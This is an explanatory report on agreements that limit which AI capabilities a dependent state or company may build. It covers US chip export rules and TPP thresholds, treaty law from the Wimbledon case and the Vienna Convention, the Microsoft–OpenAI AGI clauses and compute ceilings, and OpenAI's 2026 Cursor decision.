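# Agreements that limit which AI capabilities a dependent state or company may build

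## What is limited, who depends on whom, and what the law allows

A party that supplies something another needs for its artificial intelligence (AI) work, such as advanced chips, access to a finished model, money or military protection, can attach conditions. These may restrict which systems the recipient builds, how much computing power it holds, how it uses its systems, or who owns the company that runs them. Peace settlements and arms control treaties have contained similar bargains for a century or more. Governments and companies began applying them to AI only recently, so much of the evidence about how they work comes from other fields.

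In April 2025 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was the dependent party in such a relationship. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claimed that Tencent had installed H20 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, in a facility for training a large model (Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). NVIDIA (2025) disclosed to investors that the US government told it on 9 April that it would need an export licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely.

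Tencent's installed chips kept working, but further shipments now depended on a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. Such a licence is a weak guarantee. Under its regulation *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice, even if it hasn't found a violation. When it amended the regulation, BIS (2011) explained that a US interest that arises later in stopping the transaction, including a foreign policy interest, is enough.

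Tencent is a *dependent party*, a state or company that needs something another party can withhold. The *supplier* is whoever provides it and attaches the conditions. Here, Nvidia and the US government together were the supplier, but their interests differed. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and faced a $5.5 billion charge because it could not, while the government wanted to keep them out of Chinese supercomputers.

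### Four kinds of dependence

A party may depend on others for four things, and losing some of them does harm sooner than losing others. A party that loses its supply of *chips* keeps the ones it has and falls behind as they age. A party that uses someone else's *model* over the internet can lose access within hours, but if it holds the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) on its own machines, the supplier can withhold only the next version. Training a large model costs money long before the model earns any, so a party may need *capital* in instalments, and an investor can refuse the next payment. A state may also need *military protection*, or *recognition* by other states that it is a state, and accept limits on its weapons or technology in return.

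A state can depend on another in several ways at once. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) buys both chips and military equipment from the United States, so it is hard to tell which of these a given concession was made to secure. Countries that do not build AI can have leverage too. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on how states might design AI agents to obey treaties, raises the possibility that middle powers could open their markets only to agents that meet certain standards.

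### What a limit can restrict

A *capability limit* restricts what a system can do. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests, for instance, that states could agree to limit an agent's ability to communicate in hidden codes that people cannot interpret, or to do AI research too fast for anyone to control.

An *input limit* restricts the resources needed to build an AI capability. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that tightened its controls on large clusters of advanced chips and added controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

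A *use limit* restricts what the owner does with the technology. American rules have restricted the sale of chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, and the Institute for Progress thought Tencent's facility very likely breached them.

An *ownership limit* restricts who may control the recipient. The H20 requirement had one because it also covered companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. BIS attached another to chip approvals for two Emirati companies, which must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

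A party can satisfy one of these limits and still defeat the purpose of another. A company that meets every American ownership requirement may still train a dangerous model, and a company with few chips may find a more efficient way to train one.

### Why most agreements use proxies

Capability limits are the hardest to check, even though they seem the natural choice when the worry is what a system can do. An inspector can test for a capability only once the model is finished, and a test that doesn't find it doesn't prove that it is absent. Testing may also require access to the model, which its owner will want to keep secret. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the monitoring that reassures the other side can expose sensitive information.

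Negotiators therefore tend to choose a *proxy limit*, a rule on something measurable that stands in for the capability. Chips, for example, are physical objects that an inspector can count before anyone uses them for training.

Two proxies recur. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Total processing performance* (TPP) is a property of a single chip, and American export rules rest on it. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

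TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. An exporter can take the trillions of operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet and multiply by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If the datasheet also gives a faster rate for sparse matrices, which consist largely of zeros, the exporter must still use the rate for dense ones.

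The H20 makes a good worked example. Published specifications put it at about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, on dense matrices:

148 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast and the answer is the same, because 296 × 8 is also 2,368.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, a data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a lower TPP can still be controlled, depending on its *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 is controlled if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of roughly 2.9. It therefore misses the 2,400 TPP threshold by 32 points and the 3.2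 density threshold by about 0.3.

Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market with those thresholds in view. When the US government restricted the chip in April 2025, it used different measures. Nvidia reported that the new requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth (how fast a chip fetches data), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. Any proxy has this weakness, because engineers can build right up to a threshold once it is public, and the supplier then has to find another measure.

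The same chip also shows how far apart the two measures are. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 H20s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed. Its training compute is

148 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 10,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using twice as many chips, or running them for twice as many days, would double the training compute without changing the total processing performance (TPP) of each chip. A rule on TPP therefore limits how powerful the chips a party buys can be, but only a rule on training compute limits the size of the training run.

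Regulators use chips' processing power as a proxy for what AI models might eventually be able to do, but a factory that makes chips to another firm's design may have no reliable way to know their total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has factories and packaging firms presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest category. An approved designer can rebut the presumption with a datasheet. In some circumstances, an attestation that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors also rebuts it, which makes transistor count a proxy for processing power. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, applicants for licences to export AI chips must also state the total TPP of each item, so the agency can add up computing power instead of counting units.

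### Legal forms, and who can change them

| Form | Who makes it | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States | The parties together; one alone only on grounds in the treaty or in general treaty law |
| Non-binding declaration | States, companies or both | Any signatory, at a political cost |
| Export licence or licence exception | The supplier's government | That government alone |
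| Private contract | Companies, sometimes with a state | The parties together, or one alone where the contract or governing law permits |

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called, so a document's title doesn't settle which row it belongs in. A "framework" or a "memorandum" can be a treaty if the states meant to create legal obligations, but a contract between two companies can't be one.

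For a dependent party, the export licence is the least secure of the four. The supplier's government writes the terms and can withdraw them. The regulation in the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* extends that power to licence exceptions, which let a buyer receive goods without an individual licence. Changes can also come quickly. BIS's July 2026 rule on the UAE took effect four days before the Federal Register published it, and an exemption in the export control statute meant BIS did not have to invite public comment. That rule favoured the buyer, but BIS can use the same procedure for a rule that disadvantages the buyer.

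Many arrangements combine several forms. Two governments strike a deal, the supplier's regulator writes the supplier's commitments into a rule, and companies sign contracts to carry out the deal. One side can then find it easier to withdraw than the other. For example, a state might accept a cap on its AI capabilities under a treaty it cannot change alone, but receive chips under a licence the supplier can cancel immediately. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the difficulty of keeping promises to share AI's benefits enforced over time as one of the main obstacles to AI agreements.

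### Whether a state can bind itself in this way

One objection to these agreements is that a sovereign state cannot sign away part of its freedom to act. Germany made a version of that argument in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) before the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the League of Nations had set up to settle disputes between states.

The *Wimbledon* was an English steamship on charter to a French company. In March 1921 it arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and its neutrality orders prohibited the transit of arms to either side, so the canal authorities turned the ship away. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the vessels of all nations at peace with it. Britain,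 France, Italy and Japan brought a case against Germany.

Germany argued that a general right of passage could not take away its rights as a neutral, because those rights were an essential part of its sovereignty and it could not renounce them in advance. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument and ruled against Germany. It reasoned that a treaty obligation restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting one, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". It pointed to the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted partial restrictions that were meant to be perpetual. Three of the twelve judges dissented, according to the International Court of Justice's *Series A*, a list of the older court's judgments.

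Although the judgment is about a canal, its reasoning covers any promise to do or not do a particular thing, including a promise not to train models above a certain size. It also shows why drafters need precise terms. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly in case of doubt, and refused to do so here only because Article 380 was plain. On that approach, a dependent state would have considerable room to dispute what a ban on "dangerous" AI covers, but very little if the ban were on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

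Germany had accepted Article 380 as a defeated power, but the Court did not treat that as a reason to doubt the obligation. The law has since changed. Under Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty is void if a party procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Later acceptance does not cure this defect, although it can cure fraud or error.

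Article 52 mentions only force, and whether economic pressure should also count has long been disputed and remains unresolved. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of mainly developing states wanted to add economic and political pressure. Opponents feared that almost any unequal treaty would then be open to challenge. The conference left the article unchanged and adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. Coercion is hard to distinguish from bargaining. A supplier that refuses to sell chips without conditions is withholding something the buyer usually had no right to. A supplier that cuts off an established supply to extract a new concession looks worse, though still not like force. As the text stands, a state that accepted an AI limit for fear of losing its chip supply would probably find it hard to have the treaty declared void.

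Getting out later is also difficult. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows for these routes:

- **Withdrawal.** Under Article 54 a party may leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty is silent, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice.
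- **Breach.** Article 60 lets one party to a two-sided treaty suspend or end it after a material breach by the other, which means an unjustified repudiation or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many parties, a single state may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret weapons programme might.
- **Changed circumstances.** Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

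Breach matters most to a dependent party. If the treaty promises chips and the supplier stops sending them, the dependent state has a strong case for suspending its own limit. If the chips came under an ordinary export licence, the supplier may have breached no obligation, and the limit still applies. Changed circumstances would be a weak ground for leaving an AI treaty, because states that sign a treaty about a fast-moving technology can hardly claim later that they did not foresee the change.

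None of these rules governs a licence that BIS grants to an exporter or a contract between two companies, so the legal form has to be established case by case. Five questions cover the rest. Did the agreement limit a capability, an input, a use or ownership? How was the limit measured, and how closely did that measure track what people were worried about? Who checked compliance, and what could they see? What did the dependent party receive, and could the supplier take it back? What ended or loosened the limit, such as a date in the text, a breach, a change of government or technical progress that made the numerical threshold outdated?

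## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019–2026

In 2019 Microsoft agreed to fund OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, in return for rights to its technology. For some years the contract also limited what Microsoft could build in its own AI laboratories. The companies have amended it several times since 2019. Little of the text is public. The companies have announced some terms, but others are known only from journalists who saw documents or spoke to insiders, and those deserve more caution.

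OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft depended on OpenAI for models good enough to put in its products. In terms of limits on AI development, Microsoft was the dependent party and OpenAI the supplier, though Microsoft was by far the larger company.

### The 2019 clause on AGI

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing before Microsoft invested in it. In 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million, according to The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*, which draws on emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A year later Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said the next stage of its work would need about $300 million worth of computing. Several Microsoft executives couldn't see what Microsoft would get in return. They also feared that OpenAI would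 "storm off to Amazon", a rival in cloud computing, which gave OpenAI some bargaining power from the start. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

When OpenAI announced the investment, it wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The contract became public years later as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter used almost the same words.

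Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, but OpenAI's board could cut it off sooner if it decided that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this clause in 2019, because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to prevent a single profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

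Probably no one could have applied the definition in a way both companies accepted. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and it may or may not include physical work. The definition also leaves open whether the system must beat an average worker or an expert, and whether it counts if it costs more to run than the worker earns. OpenAI's board would have had to settle these questions while OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI.

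### The profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies reportedly added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI". In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, The Information later reported that Microsoft's share of that figure was $92 billion at the time.

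Neither company has announced this test, but a court record supports part of the arithmetic. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investment, according to Bloomberg's report from the Musk trial, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). This confirms that the number was a business goal, but not that it was part of a definition of AGI.

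The profit test still required a forecast, even though a sum of money looks easier to verify than "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had to determine only that the technology was *capable* of generating the profits, not that OpenAI had earned them. That would have meant estimating future prices, the cost of running the models and the strength of competitors, and then deciding how much of the profit to credit to the AI and how much to, say, the sales force. Microsoft, which stood to lose its exclusive rights if the test was met, also had to approve the method for making the determination, so OpenAI's board could no longer settle the matter alone.

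The two chief executives also disagreed about what would count as AGI. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested in 2025 that AGI was close. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be global economic growth of 10 percent a year.

### The bar until 2030 and the reported ceiling

Besides the AGI clause, which limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, the contract had a separate term limiting what Microsoft could develop. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. According to Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*, the bar restricted the company to smaller models and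 post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run.

The contract backed up this bar with a numerical cap on how large a model Microsoft could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. They quote Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. His remark is the best public evidence that the cap existed, since he worked under it, but he gave no figure.

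The unit is uncertain too. Goldman and Kahn say the contract measured the limit in FLOPS, which they explain both as a speed, in calculations per second, and as a rough approximation of the total computing power used in training. Only a limit on the total, which drafters of AI treaties tend to propose, would have restricted the size of a training run.

The contract paired a capability limit with a proxy limit, as defined earlier. This made sense because a team can work on "AGI" for years under another name, while the size of a training run can be compared with a fixed threshold. Enforcing the proxy limit still required knowing how large the runs were, but Microsoft trained its models on its own machines, and neither company has described an auditor, a reporting duty or a right of inspection. OpenAI trained its models largely in Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft could probably estimate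 the size of OpenAI's training runs better than OpenAI could estimate Microsoft's.

OpenAI could also hold Microsoft back less formally, by being slow to share know-how. According to The Decoder, Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. This kind of limit needed no inspections because OpenAI controlled it directly.

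### The October 2025 revision

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2025). The contract remains private, but from this point on the companies have described its main terms themselves.

Three of the changes concern limits on AI development:

- **An expert panel.** If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now verify the declaration.
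- **Freedom to pursue AGI.** Microsoft could "now" do so, alone or with other companies. That one word comes close to an official admission that the earlier bar existed.
- **Compute thresholds.** If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to thresholds "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

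The panel addressed one weakness of the 2019 clause, since OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Contracts can work with vague terms as long as the parties agree on who interprets them, and commercial arbitrators often rule on such terms. But the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members or what evidence they would consider. The panel's role was also limited to verifying a declaration by OpenAI. If Microsoft believed that OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it, nothing in the announcement let Microsoft ask the panel for a ruling.

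A finding of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access altogether under the 2019 clause, but it would have a much smaller effect under the new terms. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with it. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models and any models meant only for internal use. Those research rights would expire in 2030 even without a declaration.

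The thresholds were harder to check than the old ceiling. A checker would have had to find out how much computing power a training run used and whether the model drew on OpenAI's IP. Microsoft was free to run an independent AGI programme alongside its work with OpenAI's technology, and an engineer who had read OpenAI's training code would still know it after moving to the other project. The companies named no one to trace whether OpenAI's IP had been used, and they published neither a figure for the thresholds nor the unit of measurement. "The size of systems used to train" a model could refer to the computer cluster rather than the total number of operations.

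The thresholds also seem to have served OpenAI's commercial interests more than safety. They applied only until AGI was declared, after which the technology would presumably be at its most dangerous. They also didn't restrict models of any size that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP. They prevented Microsoft from combining OpenAI's work with far more computing power to reach AGI first.

The same agreement limited OpenAI by capability. OpenAI could now release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies didn't publish those criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether they set a maximum, a minimum or something else.

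### April 2026, and whether the thresholds survived

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news did not change the terms announced in October. Willison quotes the statement as also saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The compute thresholds were therefore still in force on 27 February.

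Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the contract again (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, with payments subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

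Willison takes that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, conclude the same. This is a reasonable conclusion, but the announcement does not contain the word "AGI". It addressed two of the matters that had depended on a declaration of AGI, separating the payments from technical progress and ending Microsoft's exclusive rights outright. It did not mention the expert panel, the compute thresholds or Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research.

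The companies' statements do not establish whether the thresholds survived. They may have, because an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change. But the thresholds were to last until a declaration of AGI, so if the companies deleted the whole procedure for declaring it, they would have had to delete the thresholds too or give them a new end date. If the thresholds are still in force, they bind Microsoft only where it uses OpenAI's IP.

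| Term | Evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board can end Microsoft's access on reaching AGI (2019) | Definition from a trial exhibit; cut-off power from The Information and The Decoder | Panel added and access protected in October 2025; apparently gone in April 2026 |
| Profit test of about $100 billion (2023) | Press reports of investor documents | Never announced; fate unclear |
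| No AGI of Microsoft's own until 2030 | Press reports; implied by the companies in October 2025 | Ended October 2025 |
| Ceiling on the size of Microsoft's models | Goldman and Kahn, quoting Suleyman | Reported as lifted after the October 2025 revision |
| Thresholds on models built with OpenAI's IP (2025) | The companies' statement | Not mentioned in April 2026 |

### Why the limits ended before their dates

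Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the ban on Microsoft's AGI work about five years before it was due to expire. Microsoft had not broken the ban, as far as is publicly known, and OpenAI had not declared AGI. The companies dropped it because each wanted something else from the other more than it wanted to keep the existing terms.

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm, which it wanted to do partly to prepare for a sale of shares to the public. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its IP rights past 2030. According to The Decoder, it was prepared to let the talks stall, which would have blocked the share sale while leaving its existing rights intact. Microsoft came out of the talks with longer IP rights, the freedom to build AGI and a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's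 cloud services. In return, Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI also tried to reduce the 20 percent of revenue it paid to Microsoft, but failed.

By early 2026 OpenAI had other suppliers and a stronger position. Amazon had promised to invest, and OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might violate its own contract. Quartz relays a Financial Times report that Microsoft considered suing both companies, but Foley notes that Microsoft took no legal action. The April amendment allowed the sales OpenAI was already arranging and capped its payments, though the rate stayed at 20 percent.

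Microsoft also had reasons to settle. According to Foley, OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent, or roughly $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, so a long fight would have put Microsoft's largest customer at risk. Microsoft was also working with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and building up its own laboratory. Under the settlement, OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI. OpenAI gained from that change too, because under the October terms the payments had no fixed end if AGI never came.

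In both rounds, the companies traded limits on AI development along with other terms. If the stated purpose of the 2019 clause is taken seriously, the public had an interest in who would control AGI, but it was not a party to the contract. Two companies can drop a limit whenever they both want to, so a date such as 2030 binds them only while at least one still wants it.

The bar left Microsoft behind for a while. In November 2025, just after it ended, Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that his new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, the most capable of their time. Microsoft expected this delay even though it had money, chips and legal access to much of OpenAI's technology. A dependent party with fewer resources would probably need longer to catch up.

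AGI may still matter in OpenAI's other contracts. The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If so, OpenAI and Amazon may one day face the same question as OpenAI and Microsoft about who decides whether AGI has been achieved.

### Terms against competing models, and the Cursor decision

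Most customers, unlike Microsoft, accept a provider's standard terms. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models. Providers mainly worry about *distillation*, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to reproduce them, at a fraction of the cost of the original research.

Such a term limits how a customer uses what it buys, but does not limit how capable the customer's own model may become. A company can train an equally powerful model on other data without breaking the term. It sets no threshold to measure and usually has no end date. The provider can watch for suspicious patterns in the questions it receives, such as millions of similar prompts from one account, but it can't see what the customer later trains on. If it suspects a breach, it can close the account, which is much faster than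 suing.

OpenAI came close to using that remedy on a large scale in 2026. In August, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now also owns his AI company xAI, completed its purchase of the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Cursor offered its users OpenAI's models. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime.

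OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It cited a contract broken at Twitter after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not say which terms. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any breach, but it could act on suspicion alone because their contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control. The clause was in effect an ownership limit, since Cursor lost its secure supply because of who had bought it. The 76 days between the announcement and the cut-off date were the longest notice the contract provided for.

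The decision also had commercial advantages for OpenAI, which sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a means of competing. The withdrawal would have been incomplete, since developers could still have connected Cursor to OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that, in exchange, OpenAI obtained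 stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. The threat appears to have won OpenAI a tighter use limit, but the companies have not published its wording or said who will check compliance. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. Clubic relays guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data-centre space to OpenAI.

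## American export rules for AI chips, 2025–2026

The United States limits what other countries can buy for AI mainly by regulation, which does not require foreign governments to agree. The rules bind whoever makes, ships or holds the chips. A *foreign direct product rule* extends them to goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan and bound for Malaysia can need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

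The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence for which destinations, and how strictly to judge the applications. It refuses almost all applications under a *presumption of denial*, while under *case-by-case review* it weighs each one and may attach conditions that the buyer must accept to get the chips. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS tightened the rules for some buyers, loosened them for others, and abandoned its most ambitious scheme before enforcing it.

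### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to ration AI chips worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced numerical caps. Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China and Russia, could buy almost none.

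BIS set the caps in *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on dense matrices, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

| What the middle tier could buy | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
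| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

BIS judged that the smallest allowance provided too little computing power to pose a significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The largest was for *validated end users*, companies that BIS would vet once and then let buy chips without a licence for each shipment. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that "universal" validated-end-user status was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and "national" status to companies from anywhere else except the embargoed countries and Macau.

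Even companies with universal status faced limits on where they could build. Those from allied countries could own any number of chips but could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. They also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, which no earlier American rule had done. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights private. Sending these weights abroad would generally have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the favoured countries. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on American-controlled chips. BIS left out open-weight models because anyone can download them.

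This was the closest American export law came to limiting AI capabilities. It used training compute as a proxy for capability, but it applied to finished models as well as chips.

In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the control on model weights, the low-volume allowance and the validated end-user programme for data centres. It kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which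 the later controls still depend.

### H200-class chips for China

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the administration began to let companies sell China better chips. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but later that year it approved the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

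BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 according to published specifications, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just above that chip's. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit.

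The conditions cover the volume of sales, the chips themselves and the customer:

- The exporter may ship no more of a product to China and Macau than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory picks the sample and may have no financial interest in the deal.
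- The Chinese customer must screen its own users and keep out unauthorised ones, including those who would use the chips over the internet. The application must list remote users from China and six other countries.
- The sale must comply with the American controls on military uses and military users.

The 50% ceiling is relative to US shipments, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. BIS said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the ceiling applies to each product separately, so every additional chip model that qualifies has its own allowance. It also excludes chips that China makes or already owns, so it doesn't measure how China's total computing power compares with America's.

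None of these conditions limits how capable a model a civilian customer may train.

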